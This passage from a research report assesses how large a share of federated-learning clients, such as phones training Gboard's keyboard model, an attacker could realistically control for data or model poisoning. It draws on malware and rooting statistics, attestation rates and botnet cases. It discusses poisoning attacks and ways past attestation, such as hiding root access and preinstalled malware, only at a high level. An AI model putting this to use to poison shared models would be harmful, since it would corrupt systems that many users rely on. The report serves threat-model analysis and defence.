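The two cited sources are also closely connected. The survey grew out of a Google workshop in June 2019. Google's web page for the event, *federated learning 2019* (2019), gives the attendance as about 50 academics and 50 Google employees and names Peter Kairouz as an organiser. Kairouz then co-edited the survey and co-wrote *Back to the Drawing Board*. Daniel Ramage, another of that paper's four authors, also contributed to the survey and to the 2019 paper on Google's training system. Agreement between these sources therefore reflects the view of one well-informed group and is not independent confirmation.

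The estimate is expert judgement, but there are reasons to take it seriously. Kairouz and Ramage worked at Google, which runs the largest known deployment as well as Android's attestation and malware scanning, so they could have known things that outsiders could not, such as how many phones fail attestation. Their co-authors, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, had published one of the attacks whose assumptions the paper calls unrealistic, so they were arguing partly against their own earlier work.

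However, Google had an interest in concluding that its system was safe, and the paper gives no dataset, method or margin of error for either percentage. Outside researchers can assess the argument that compromising phones is difficult and expensive, but they can't tell from the paper whether the resulting limit should be 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percent.

### Rival figures

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) divides poisoning research into two groups. In the first, an attacker compromises less than 1 percent of the real clients in a well-protected system such as Gboard or Siri. In the second, an attacker floods a less secure system with fake clients, which make up more than 10 percent of the total. The paper concentrates on model poisoning, so the comparable earlier ceiling is 0.01 percent, a hundredth of the paper's 1 percent figure.

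Neither figure is a measurement, and the two are not independent opinions, because Houmansadr co-wrote both papers. The 1 percent figure doesn't describe the first group well. Mozaffari and colleagues cite three works for it, including the 2021 attack paper by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, which *Back to the Drawing Board* lists among those that assumed 20 percent or more. Their own experiments also include attackers who compromise 100 or 200 of 1,000 real clients.

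More usefully, they show how an attacker can combine compromised and fake clients. In one example, the attacker compromises one client out of 1,000, or 0.1 percent, trains an image generator on that client's data, and uses it to supply 111 fake clients with realistic images. The attacker then controls 112 of 1,111 clients, about 10 percent. So even if an attacker can compromise very few clients, their total share can be much larger in a system that lets fake clients in. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that Gboard and Siri keep fake clients out, but they expect apps built on third-party code to be more exposed.

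Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) give a much higher figure in *BadSampler*. They criticise earlier attacks for requiring too many clients, describe a share below 20 percent as realistic, and assume at most 10 percent, which they attribute to "production FL settings". That 10 percent is 100 times the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues give for data poisoning in production systems.

The lower ceiling may be the appropriate comparison, which would make the gap a thousandfold. Liu and colleagues call their attack data poisoning, but it leaves the data unchanged and replaces the part of the client's software that chooses which examples to train on, so that the model sees too many difficult ones. This requires altering the training process, which is closer to the access that model poisoning requires. They suggest inserting the malicious code during the system's development or maintenance. But an attacker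 who managed that could reach every client that installed the altered software, so it is not clear why the share would stop at 10 percent.

Chen and colleagues, writing in March 2026, consider it practical for an attacker to control 1 to 10 percent of clients, or 10 million to 100 million phones in a population of a billion. The low end is ten times the 2021 ceiling for data poisoning, and the high end is a thousand times the ceiling for model poisoning. Yet they reject shares of 20 to 50 percent because building and running a large botnet of compromised clients is expensive, the same reason Shejwalkar and colleagues give in nearly the same words.

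Chen and colleagues call their range a real-world scheme and cite two papers that they list elsewhere as backdoor attacks, but they do not derive the range from that expense. Their experiments have 100 clients, so the smallest nonzero share they can simulate is 1 percent. The older ceilings would be a tenth and a hundredth of a client. The range therefore appears to run from the smallest share the simulation allows to the 10 percent customary in backdoor research.

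The recommended range could still be right for some systems. One percent of Gboard's Portuguese population is only 8,300 phones, and an attacker who could concentrate phones there might well reach that number. But Chen and colleagues do not make that argument, and they recommend the range for cross-device systems in general.

The table compares the grounds for each figure. None of the sources counted infected or rooted phones.

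| Source | Share presented as realistic or necessary | Stated grounds | In a population of 1 million real phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | up to 0.01% for model poisoning, 0.1% for data poisoning | expert discussion and a survey | 100 or 1,000 phones |
| Mozaffari and colleagues | under 1% compromised, or over 10% fake | a division of earlier papers into two groups | under 10,000 phones, or over 111,000 fakes |
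| Liu and colleagues | up to 10% | "production FL settings" | up to 100,000 phones |
| Chen and colleagues | 1–10% | earlier attack papers | 10,000 to 100,000 phones |
| Mouri and colleagues | about 20% | earlier attack papers | 200,000 phones |

Mouri and colleagues answer only a small part of the argument in *Back to the Drawing Board*, by Shejwalkar and colleagues. They cite it for the claim that coordinating many compromised clients costs too much and risks detection, a problem their attack avoids. But Shejwalkar and colleagues were mainly concerned with the difficulty of obtaining the phones, breaking into them and hiding from malware scanners, so the new attack gives little reason to raise the ceiling from 0.01 percent to 20 percent.

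## Measurements of how many phones are infected or rooted

Google and several security companies measure how many phones carry harmful software. Their figures provide a check on the expert estimates, which aren't based on any published count of phones. Rates published since 2016 range from 0.003 percent of phones that employers manage to more than 24 percent of one security vendor's customers. They vary this much largely because companies and researchers count different apps, on different phones, over different periods. Many of the apps they count couldn't poison a shared model.

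Estimates also varied widely in the early years of Android. *The Company You Keep* (2013) collected several. A press release claimed that 32.8 million devices were infected in 2012, or 4.3 percent of the estimated total. The security vendor Lookout reported a rate of 2.61 percent among its own users, mostly due to advertising software. The only independent study at the time put the rate in the United States below 0.0009 percent, nearly 5,000 times lower than the press release implied.

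### What an infected phone lets an attacker do

Android runs each app in a sandbox. Google's *Android Security Explained* (2026) states that an app can't reach another app's data, files or memory unless the user allows it. A malicious app confined to its sandbox can show unwanted adverts or secretly click on them, but it can't read or change the text a keyboard has stored for training or the updates the keyboard sends. An attacker with such an app on a million phones would therefore control none of the keyboard's clients. The exception is harmful code inside the app that does the training, for example in a component its developer took from another company.

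Other malware can change what the user enters or stores, for example through accessibility services, which let an app read the screen and operate the phone on behalf of people with disabilities. In a reply to Bigdogburr in *Are managed Android devices really prone to malware?*, a Google employee's post on the company's forum for business customers, one reader warned that malicious apps with this permission can manipulate the user's input. Bigdogburr thought the warning referred to an older problem with apps that draw over the screen, which Android has since restricted.

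Malware of this kind could support data poisoning but not model poisoning. Even data poisoning might fail if the malware inserts text directly into a message, because that text may never pass through the keyboard, and the keyboard would then not train on it.

Root-level malware controls the operating system, so the sandbox no longer stops it. It can alter the keyboard's software or rewrite an update before the phone sends it. Model poisoning requires this level of access. Attackers can get it by exploiting a flaw in Android or by planting malware before the phone is sold. Google's *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (2019) reports that attackers shifted towards planting malware in the supply chain because exploits had become harder. In some cases, altered system code injected malware into every app on the phone.

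Attestation should catch many root-level infections, but perhaps not preinstalled ones. Android's startup check, Verified Boot, looks for unauthorised changes to the operating system, and may find none if the malware was already there when the manufacturer approved the system. Google therefore scans manufacturers' software before certifying new phones, and says this stopped 242 infected versions in 2018.

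### Google's rates for Android

Google's broadest figures come from Play Protect, the malware scanner on Android phones that run Google's services. It checks apps from every source, including those from outside Google Play. In 2018, Google found at least one potentially harmful app on 0.45 percent of devices with Play Protect, or about nine million of two billion. The rate was 0.08 percent for devices that used only Google Play and 0.68 percent for those that had installed apps from elsewhere. If those two groups cover all devices, the rates imply that about 60 percent had installed apps from outside Google Play.

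Google's broad definition of harmful apps includes trojans, spyware, phishing apps and, since 2018, apps that click on adverts without the user's consent. In the United States, eight of the ten most common harmful apps were either tools that users wanted or apps that did them little direct harm. Google doesn't say how many of the affected phones had root-level malware, so we can't treat 0.45 percent as the share of phones that an attacker could use for model poisoning.

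The rate had been 0.56 percent in 2017 and about 0.71 percent in late 2016, according to Google's *Android Security 2016 Year In Review* (2017). However, Google changed its method in 2018. It began counting advert-clicking apps, which raised the rate, and stopped counting installations that users went ahead with after seeing a warning, which lowered it. An attacker who persuades people to ignore warnings could therefore control phones that the figure leaves out.

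The rate also depended on the version of Android. In 2018 it was 0.65 percent for Android 5 and 0.18 percent for Android 9, then the newest version. Google's federated learning system required a fairly recent version, so phones that train models may be infected less often than the average phone.

More recent figures are narrower in scope. At launch, Google's online transparency report compared phones that used only Google Play with phones that also used other sources (Google, 2018). The later version, *Android ecosystem security*, gives a rolling 12-month rate for harmful apps from Google Play alone. Bigdogburr cites a rate of 0.009 percent from the 2024 data and adds that many of those apps were badly written and posed no threat, but doesn't specify whether the rate covers all phones or only phones that employers manage. Google had earlier reported 0.003 percent for managed phones in *How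 we’re blocking malware on Android Enterprise devices*.

The newer figure of 0.009 percent leaves out apps from sources other than Google Play, which accounted for most of the risk in 2018, so the drop from 0.45 percent doesn't show a fiftyfold improvement. The newer figure is close to the expert ceiling of 0.01 percent for model poisoning only by coincidence, because an app from Google Play would normally stay in its sandbox.

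Google's *Keeping Google Play & Android app ecosystems safe in 2025* reports totals but not the share of devices infected. Play Protect identified 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play. A newer fraud protection feature, covering 2.8 billion devices, blocked 266 million risky installation attempts. That is nearly one attempt for every ten devices, but it isn't an infection rate, because these installations were blocked and a single phone can account for many attempts.

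None of these figures includes phones that run Android without Google's certification, which Bigdogburr says Google cannot see. The omission matters little for Gboard if attestation keeps such phones out of training, but a company that trains models without attestation could have many of them in its population.

### What security companies' customers encounter

Rates from security companies are much higher. In *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020), Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge studied 12.2 million Android devices from June to September 2019. The devices belonged to one security vendor's customers who had agreed to share data, and two of the three researchers worked for NortonLifeLock. The team looked up apps on VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, and counted an app as unwanted if at least four programs flagged it.

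By that definition, 18.3 percent of the devices had at least one unwanted app during the four months. Requiring only two programs to agree raises the figure to 24.3 percent, and requiring 14 lowers it to 10.0 percent. Malware appeared on 11.2 percent of devices. A milder category, which includes aggressive advertising software and rooting tools, appeared on 11.1 percent, and some devices had both. The researchers consider the 18.3 percent a lower bound because they could check only 13 percent of the app files and treated the rest as harmless.

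The malware rate is about 25 times Google's rate for harmful apps in 2018. Much of the gap could be due to timing, because Google's figure describes what a scan finds on a phone, while Kotzias and colleagues count every device that had an unwanted app at any point in four months. The vendor's software looks up an app before deciding whether to warn the customer, so a device still counts if its owner deletes the app immediately.

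A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If infections begin evenly over a period of T days and last d days on average, the share of phones infected at one moment is roughly

share infected at one moment = share infected during the period × d / T

If 11.2 percent of devices were infected at some point over 122 days and infections lasted five days on average, 0.46 percent would be infected at any moment, almost the same as Google's 0.45 percent. Nobody measured how long infections lasted, so this shows only that both rates could be right. An earlier study that Kotzias and colleagues cite also suggests this. It covered six million devices for a single month in 2015 and found rates of 0.10 to 0.71 percent for each of five kinds of malware.

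The share of phones infected at one moment is more relevant to model poisoning, which needs the malware to be on a phone when the server selects that phone. For data poisoning, the four-month figure is more relevant, because corrupted data might stay on the phone after the owner has removed the malware.

The sample is not representative of the world's phones either. The United States, India and Japan supplied more than half the devices, while Indonesia, Nigeria and several other large countries supplied few. People who install security software may be more careful than average, or they may have installed it because their phones were already malfunctioning.

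The security vendor Kaspersky publishes newer data, but most of it doesn't give an infection rate. *IT threat evolution in Q3 2025. Mobile statistics* draws on data that Kaspersky users share voluntarily. Kaspersky's products blocked 47 million attacks by malware and unwanted software that quarter, and 15.78 percent of attacked users encountered trojans. That percentage excludes users who weren't attacked. If one user in ten was attacked, for example, about 1.6 percent of all users would have encountered trojans, and even that would be a rate of blocked attacks rather than infections.

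Counts of new malware samples are an even poorer guide to how many phones are infected. In its statistics for the second quarter of 2026, Kaspersky reports that the Creduz family made up a much larger share of new banking malware samples, although few Kaspersky users encountered it. The company suspects criminals were testing many versions before a larger campaign.

### Phones that their owners have rooted

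Rooting a phone removes the main technical obstacle to model poisoning, but the owner usually still controls the phone. Zimperium, which sells mobile security to businesses, reports the most recent rates in *Catch Me If You Can* (2025). Among its customers' devices, 1 in 400 Android phones (0.25 percent) was rooted, and 1 in 2,500 iPhones (0.04 percent) was jailbroken, the iPhone equivalent of rooting.

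Across Android and iOS combined, the rate was 0.1 percent. For the three figures to agree, about 70 percent of the devices must have been iPhones, far above their share of the world market. Employers may also forbid rooting, so the rate among private phones could be higher. Zimperium can count only the rooting it detects, and popular rooting tools try to hide it. Magisk, for example, can hide rooting from apps and still work with those that use Play Integrity, Google's current attestation service.

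Both rates are above the upper limit experts give for model poisoning, but they are rates of phones modified by their owners, who are mostly enthusiasts. In a population of 3.24 million phones, such as Gboard's German one, 0.25 percent would be 8,100 phones belonging to thousands of different people. An outside attacker would have to recruit those people or infect their phones.

Rooted phones may be easier to infect than other phones. Zimperium found that malware attacks were 3.5 times as frequent on rooted devices. If rooted phones are also 3.5 times as likely as Google's overall rate of 0.45 percent to carry a harmful app, about 1.6 percent of them would carry one, or about 0.004 percent of all phones. This estimate is rough because it combines two different samples and an attack rate with an infection rate, but it suggests that the overlap between rooted and infected phones is far smaller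 than either group.

Of these figures, only the iPhone jailbreaking rate is relevant to Apple's federated learning system. It doesn't measure how many iPhones an outsider controls, and it might not include phones taken over by spyware without their owners' knowledge.

### Phones that fail attestation

Google published attestation results by country in its review of 2016, when the service was called SafetyNet. The basic check tested whether a device behaved like a working Android device with its security model intact. A stricter check also tested whether the device matched the profile of a model that had passed Google's compatibility tests. In the 20 countries with the most Google Play users, 3 to 13 percent of devices failed the basic check and 3 to 35 percent failed the stricter one, depending on the country.

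These rates are far above the rooting rate that Zimperium found, but rooting is only one reason a phone can fail. Thailand had the largest gap between the two checks, with 5 percent of phones failing the basic check and 35 percent failing the stricter one. Most of the phones that failed there apparently had a working security model but no matching certified profile, possibly because their manufacturers never had them certified.

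If the server requires attestation, phones that fail don't train, so the attacker's share depends on how many compromised phones pass, not on the overall failure rate. Compromised phones can pass because they hide the changes or because the malware came with approved software. Google didn't measure how many do. If attestation rejects 5 percent of honest phones but none of the attacker's, the attacker's share rises slightly because about 5 percent fewer phones take part.

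Recent research has studied apps rather than devices. MacDonald and Herwig, in *AttestLens* (2026), searched 125,421 app files for signs that developers use Play Integrity. This search measures how widely developers have adopted attestation, but not how many phones fail it. Google says apps now make more than 20 billion Play Integrity checks a day and that it added hardware-backed signals in 2025 to make devices harder to fake, but it gives no failure rate. The 2016 figures are therefore useful mainly for comparing countries.

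### Differences between countries

The table shows Google's harmful-app rates from 2018 and attestation rates from 2016 for the five largest Android markets and four other countries.

| Country | Devices with harmful apps | Failed basic attestation | Failed stricter attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.65% | 4% | 14% |
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | 6% |
| Brazil | 0.23% | 4% | 7% |
| Indonesia | above 0.65% | 11% | 21% |
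| Russia | below 0.45% | 7% | 20% |
| Germany | not given | 5% | 7% |
| Japan | not given | 3% | 3% |
| Thailand | not given | 5% | 35% |
| Turkey | not given | 13% | 21% |

India's rate of harmful apps was almost three times Brazil's. The kind of infection varied more than the rate. In India, Google found mostly trojans, backdoors and apps that download other malware, many of them pre-installed. In Russia, seven of the ten most common harmful apps were pre-installed trojans, although the overall rate was below the world average. In the United States, only one of the ten was pre-installed, and only on a single model from one carrier. A Russian phone with a harmful app was therefore more likely to have malware with deep access than an American one.

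Pre-installed malware can also concentrate an attacker's phones in one population. Four of Brazil's ten most common harmful apps came on phones from a single Brazilian manufacturer. Google warns that a harmful app pre-installed on even a fairly unpopular model can affect hundreds of thousands of people. If 200,000 infected phones all took part in Gboard's Brazilian population of 16.6 million, they would make up 1.2 percent of it. That share would exceed both expert ceilings, even though Brazil had the lowest rate of the five largest markets.

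Kaspersky's rates by country are much higher because they count users who encountered an attack. In an older quarterly report, Kaspersky put the share of its users attacked by mobile malware at 81.37 percent in Iran, 18.91 percent in Yemen, the next highest country, and 10.65 percent in India. Iran's rate is hard to compare with other countries' rates. Kaspersky included every country with at least 10,000 users of its mobile products, so some national samples may have been small and unusual.

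### From all infections to one attacker's share

A total infection rate includes phones infected by every operator. Any one operator controls at most all of those phones, and usually far fewer. Kotzias and colleagues also counted malware families, which are groups of related programs, so their data allow a closer estimate.

| What the researchers found, June to September 2019 | Devices | Share of the 12.2 million |
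|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted app | 2.2 million | 18.3% |
| Any malware | 1.4 million | 11.2% |
| Necro, the largest malware family | 680,000 | 5.6% |
| Banking trojans, 17 families together | 30,000 | 0.25% |
| Triada, a root-level family | 29,000 | 0.24% |
| Wroba, the largest banking trojan | 21,000 | 0.17% |
| AgentSmith, which replaces other apps | 16,000 | 0.13% |

Necro is the best evidence that one attacker could control a large share of infected phones. It appeared on about half of all devices with malware and spread inside popular apps such as the document scanner CamScanner. Necro is a dropper, a program that installs other malware, but it is confined to the sandbox of the app that contains it. Its operator would need a further exploit to reach a keyboard app's model updates.

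AgentSmith replaces apps such as WhatsApp with modified versions. If it replaced an app that trains a model, the attacker could change the training software without controlling the whole phone. Attestation is meant to detect this too, since it checks the app as well as the device.

Several criminal groups may use the same malware family, or one group may run several families. Vendors also divide families into variants, which can make control look more fragmented than it is. In a 2025 table, Kaspersky lists at least five variants of Triada, each affecting between 1.4 and 3.8 percent of attacked users. Together they could account for up to 11.7 percent, or less if some users encountered more than one. The table doesn't show whether one group ran them all.

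The family counts are also incomplete. Kotzias and colleagues could assign a family to only 76 percent of the unwanted app files, and they suspect that banking trojans often escaped classification because their code changes frequently. A measured total is an upper limit only for detected infections. It doesn't cover phones that an attacker bought, or phones that a newly discovered flaw might expose later.

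The expert ceiling for model poisoning is 0.01 percent of clients. Triada reached 0.24 percent of the vendor's customers over four months, or 24 times that ceiling. If infections lasted only five days on average, the share at any moment would be about 0.01 percent, but it was probably higher because root-level malware resists removal. However, attestation would have excluded some of those phones, and several operators may have shared the total. The largest root-level operator in that sample therefore plausibly controlled between 0.01 and 0.24 percent of customers' phones before attestation. The expert ceiling is at the bottom of this range, so it could be too low by a factor of ten or more if attestation fails.

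For data poisoning, the ceiling of 0.1 percent fits the measurements better. Of the malware measured, banking trojans come closest to being able to interfere with what a user enters, and the largest family reached 0.17 percent over four months. That is slightly above the ceiling, but Shejwalkar and colleagues gave the ceiling only as an order of magnitude. An attacker would also have to make a banking trojan produce text that the keyboard trains on, and these counts don't show whether any could do that.

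A share of 10 percent is much harder to reconcile with the data. Only the totals for all malware or all unwanted apps are that high, and most of those apps could not alter another app's training data or updates. At Google's rate for Brazil, about 38,000 phones in Gboard's Brazilian population would have harmful apps of any kind, run by any operator. An attacker would need 1.66 million phones, more than 40 times as many, to control 10 percent of that population.

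## Recorded cases of mass device compromise

Court filings, police notices and security companies' research describe several botnets of more than a million devices. Unlike infection rates, which combine the work of many attackers, these records show roughly how many devices one operator or group has controlled. The largest of the six cases below involved about 25 million phones, a quarter of what an attacker would need to hold 10 percent of a billion-device population. All six botnets had more than 300,000 devices, which is 10 percent of a population of three million. However, four of the six consisted mainly of television boxes or gave the operator little more than the use of each device's internet connection.

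### Two operators that controlled phones

CopyCat, a family of Android malware, is the best evidence that the expert ceiling for model poisoning could be too low. Check Point Research's *How the CopyCat malware infected Android devices around the world* (2017) reports that one of the malware's command servers recorded more than 14 million infected devices in April and May 2016. The malware had rooted about 8 million of them. CopyCat also inserted code into the process that starts every Android app, so it could interfere with any app. An operator with that access could have changed a keyboard app's model update before the phone sent it.

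Eight million phones would be 0.8 percent of a billion, which is 80 times the 0.01 percent ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues give for model poisoning.

The operators used the phones to show adverts and claim credit for app installations, which earned them an estimated $1.5 million, most of it in two months. Check Point Research suspects there were other command servers, so the botnet may have been larger. The company told Google about CopyCat in March 2017, almost a year after the peak. Google replied that it had contained the campaign and that far fewer devices were still infected.

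Most of the victims of the CopyCat malware were in Asia. techpartner.news' *CopyCat malware infects more than 14 million Android devices* reports 3.84 million infections in India and just over a million each in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Indonesia. The malware rooted phones through flaws in Android 5 and earlier. All of these flaws had patches, but many owners had never installed them.

CopyCat relied on old phones, which limits what it shows about federated learning today. By 2019 Google's training system required a fairly recent version of Android, which would probably have excluded many of CopyCat's victims. Attestation should also reject a rooted phone. To repeat the attack on phones that train models, an operator would need flaws in current versions of Android and a way to hide the rooting from attestation.

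Agent Smith infected more phones but gained less control over each one. Hazum, He and colleagues, also at Check Point, estimate that it infected about 25 million devices. It spread mainly through games and other apps that people chose to install from 9Apps, an app store outside Google Play. It then used known Android flaws to replace other apps with altered copies and stopped those copies from updating. An attacker with that access could poison a model if attestation failed to detect the altered app.

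The malware could replace only apps on its list of popular targets. Developers could block the method on Android 7 and later by signing their apps with a newer scheme.

The 25 million figure is a total for the whole campaign, not the number of phones infected at one time. In the ten worst-affected countries, a device stayed infected for about two months on average. The stage in which Agent Smith replaced apps lasted about a year, from May 2018. If infections were spread evenly over that year, about four million phones would have been infected at any moment, or 0.4 percent of a billion. The peak was probably higher, because the campaign grew rapidly in the second half of 2018.

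New infections fell sharply in early 2019, before Hazum and colleagues at Check Point published their findings. That fits the low rate of 0.13 percent Kotzias and colleagues found that summer. The Check Point team traced the malware to an internet company in Guangzhou whose public business was helping Chinese developers promote their apps abroad.

### Television boxes

BADBOX 2.0 is the largest botnet whose size is stated in a court finding. Google sued 25 unnamed people over it in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. In the *Preliminary Injunction Order* of June 2025, the judge found that the defendants controlled a botnet that had infected more than ten million devices. The finding rests on Google's evidence, and the order gives no method for the count.

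An earlier estimate was about a tenth of that. HUMAN Security's *Satori Perspectives* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the company and its partners redirected nearly 500,000 devices to servers the botnet's operators didn't control. HUMAN Security described this as almost half of the affected devices, which implies a total of about one million. The botnet was still growing in June, but growth alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in three months, so the two counts probably cover different sets of devices.

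A single operator may not have controlled all ten million devices. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described four cooperating groups, of which one ran the servers, one preinstalled the malware, and two specialised in advertising fraud. The group behind the malware ran its own botnet on only "a subset" of the infected devices. Ten million is therefore an upper limit for a single group, though the four together could have agreed to use all the devices for one purpose.

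The operators had deep access because many of the devices left the factory with the malware installed. But Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes them as uncertified devices running the open-source version of Android, without Google's security protections. A server that required attestation should therefore have rejected all of them. Most were television boxes and similar products, though Tom's Guide's *Over 1 million Android devices infected with password-stealing, pre-installed botnet malware* also lists smartphones and tablets. It gives Brazil 37.6 percent of the infections and the United States 18.2 percent.

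The BADBOX 2.0 botnet was active by 2024, when HUMAN Security began blocking its fraudulent advertising. An injunction let Google have hosting companies and domain registries cut the botnet off from its servers. The operators were harder to reach because they lived in countries without extradition treaties.

XLab, a Chinese security laboratory, cautiously estimated that Kimwolf, another botnet of television boxes, had more than 1.8 million devices. Its researchers took over one of the domains that the devices contacted for orders. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports connections from 2.7 million IP addresses over three days in December 2025, with 1.83 million on the busiest day. These figures may count some boxes more than once, because home connections change address, but they also miss devices in the parts of the botnet that XLab could not see. SecurityWeek's *Kimwolf Android Botnet Grows Through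 Residential Proxy Networks* gives a figure of over 2 million from another firm, Synthient.

Kimwolf's operators could run commands and change files on the boxes, and their software tried to gain root access. The infected boxes were spread across 222 countries and regions, with the largest shares in Brazil (14.6 percent), India (12.7 percent) and the United States (9.6 percent). Kimwolf had been active since at least August 2025 and survived at least three shutdown attempts before the end of the year.

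In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets at once, including Kimwolf and Aisuru. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports that the four together comprised more than three million devices. XLab attributes Kimwolf and Aisuru to the same group, which may therefore have controlled most of those devices for a time.

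Television boxes don't normally run a phone keyboard, and nobody types messages on them. But if the server didn't require attestation, Kimwolf's operators could install the training app on the boxes and supply it with invented text. They already made money by installing apps on them. The boxes would also be available for training more of the time than phones, because they stay plugged in.

Such a box would count as a fake client. If all 1.8 million Kimwolf boxes joined a population of three million real phones, they would make up 37.5 percent of the total. Ten million BADBOX 2.0 devices would make up 77 percent. These are by far the highest shares that any of the botnets could produce, but they hold only if the server skips attestation and accepts whatever language and country each box reports.

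### Libraries inside other developers' apps

App developers often use libraries, also called software development kits (SDKs), written by other companies. A library's maker can therefore run code on millions of devices without breaking into any of them. Two companies used such libraries to build residential proxy networks, which let paying customers send internet traffic through other people's home internet connections.

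The first, IPIDEA, controlled four libraries. SecurityWeek reports that Google found more than 600 Android apps connected to the network, and that many of the apps it analysed did not disclose this to users. The devices included smartphones, television boxes and desktop computers, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Google disrupts IPIDEA's global hijacked device network* (2026). In January 2026 Google and its partners disrupted the network, and Google removed hundreds of apps that used its libraries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) puts the number of affected devices in the millions.

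Researchers at the telecoms company Lumen say in CyberScoop's *Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow* that IPIDEA recovered to nearly half its former strength within hours. It later grew past its original size, to about 10 million internet addresses. The number of devices could be higher, because several infected devices in one home can share an address, or lower, because one device's address can change over time.

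Some of the recovery may also have come from resold capacity. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) explains that operators who lose devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it. A network's advertised size can therefore include devices that run a competitor's software, and two networks can count the same device.

The second network, NetNut, belonged to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq. Google Threat Intelligence Group estimates that the network had at least two million devices worldwide, mostly smart televisions and streaming boxes. Some came with the network's software preinstalled, and others received it inside an app. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the FBI seized hundreds of the network's web domains in July 2026, about two weeks after three security firms had linked NetNut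 to a botnet called Popa. Google said the operation had cut the network's supply of devices by millions.

Controlling a proxy network does little to help an attacker poison a model. A customer who rents a connection can send traffic through a phone but can't change the apps on it. The proxy operator's code can do more, but Android's sandbox stops it from accessing the training data and updates unless it is built into the app that trains the model.

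### The botnets as shares of a population

The table's column for a population of a billion devices assumes that every device in the botnet belongs to the population. That assumption doesn't suit a population of three million, because most of these botnets were about that large or larger, and their devices were in many countries. The column for three million therefore assumes that 1 percent of each botnet's devices belong to the population. This is about three times the 0.3 percent that would belong to it if the botnet were spread evenly over a billion devices.

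| Botnet | Devices | Share of 1 billion | Share of 3 million, if 1% of the botnet is in it | Main obstacle to joining the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCat, rooted phones | 8 million | 0.8% | 2.7% | old Android versions, attestation |
| Agent Smith, whole campaign | 25 million | 2.5% | 8.3% | attestation of the altered app |
| Agent Smith, at one moment | about 4 million | 0.4% | 1.3% | attestation of the altered app |
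| BADBOX 2.0 | over 10 million | 1% | 3.3% | mostly television boxes, all uncertified |
| Kimwolf | 1.8 million | 0.18% | 0.6% | mostly television boxes |
| IPIDEA | about 10 million addresses | 1% | 3.3% | no access to other apps |
| NetNut | at least 2 million | 0.2% | 0.7% | mostly televisions, no access to other apps |

Every botnet in the table exceeds both expert ceilings for a billion devices. But in each case, an obstacle could reduce the share of devices an attacker could use to almost nothing. Only CopyCat and Agent Smith consisted of phones on which the operator could have altered an app that trains a model. Both date from before 2020 and relied on flaws that Android's developers had already fixed.

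These botnets are also unusually large. Lumen's researchers told CyberScoop that about ten botnets have around a million active victims each day. They track more than 30 groups of devices used as malicious proxies, most of which regularly have more than 100,000 victims a day. Out of a billion devices, a million is 0.1 percent and 100,000 is 0.01 percent, the same as the two ceilings. The match is partly luck, because Lumen's counts include many devices that aren't phones, but it suggests that the ceilings are reasonable for an ordinary large botnet, though some operators have controlled more.

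Governments don't necessarily control more devices than criminals. The U.S. Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Hackers* describes a botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices, or 0.02 percent of a billion. Criminals who sell advertising clicks or internet connections earn more with every device they add. An attacker who wants to spy on particular targets or damage one model may gain less from adding devices and have more reason to avoid attention.

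### Whether a double-digit share requires an insider

Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude attackers who control a double-digit percentage of clients. They think that an insider at the app's maker is more likely than a botnet operator to control that many, and that the insider could probably control the server too.

For a population of a billion, the record supports their doubts about botnets. No operator in the six cases came close to controlling 100 million devices. All the botnets Lumen can see add up to nearly 60 million internet addresses. Even if each address were one phone and one operator controlled them all, that would be about 6 percent of a billion. Lumen's researchers say the true number of infected devices is much greater, so the total might exceed 10 percent, but it would include every kind of device and be divided among dozens of rival groups.

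An insider who can slip code into the app may also control the server, depending on how the company divides its work. One engineer may have access to both at a small company, but a large company may split them between teams, leaving the insider with no access to the training. In Google's newer system, outsiders can verify the server's software, so an insider might be able to make phones upload invented data but not to alter the training unnoticed.

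#### A small national population

An outsider needs far fewer phones to reach 10 percent of a small population, but those phones must belong to that population. Agent Smith infected more than 300,000 devices in each of India, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Indonesia, Nepal and the United States, enough to make up 10 percent of a population of three million. But most of the infected phones in each country would have been outside any one such population. If infected phones are as likely as others to take part in training, the attacker's share of the population is the infection rate among eligible phones.

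Hungary had the most infections per person among the ten countries that Hazum and colleagues list. The malware reached 282,826 devices there, in a country of just under ten million people, or about 2.9 devices for every 100 people. The average device stayed infected for 1.7 months, so about 0.4 devices for every 100 people would have been infected at any one time. If only half of Hungarians used Android phones, about 5.8 percent of those phones would have been infected at some point in the campaign, and about 0.8 percent at any one time.

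Both figures are well above the expert ceilings, and an outsider reached them apparently without targeting Hungary. An attacker who concentrated on one country might do better. But the share compromised at one time would have to rise about twelvefold to reach 10 percent, and the altered apps would have to pass attestation. An outsider could therefore plausibly control around 1 percent of clients in a small country, but the small population alone doesn't make 10 percent likely.

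#### A phone maker

A company that made 15 percent of the phones in a country could reach a double-digit share of the phones training a model there. It writes or approves the system software on every phone it sells, so it could in principle interfere with any app. But it would have no access to a server run by Google or Meta. This attacker therefore fits the usual threat model, in which clients are dishonest and the server is honest, contrary to what Shejwalkar and colleagues argue. Their argument does hold for Apple, which both makes the phones and runs the training.

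In BADBOX 2.0, preinstalled malware reached millions of devices, but these were cheap, uncertified products. A maker of certified phones has to submit its software to Google's checks before sale, and it would risk its whole business if anyone discovered tampering. That risk would deter a dishonest employee or supplier less. Google has found preinstalled malware on certified phones, for example in Brazil, but none of the six botnets included 10% or more of a country's certified phones.

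#### A third-party library

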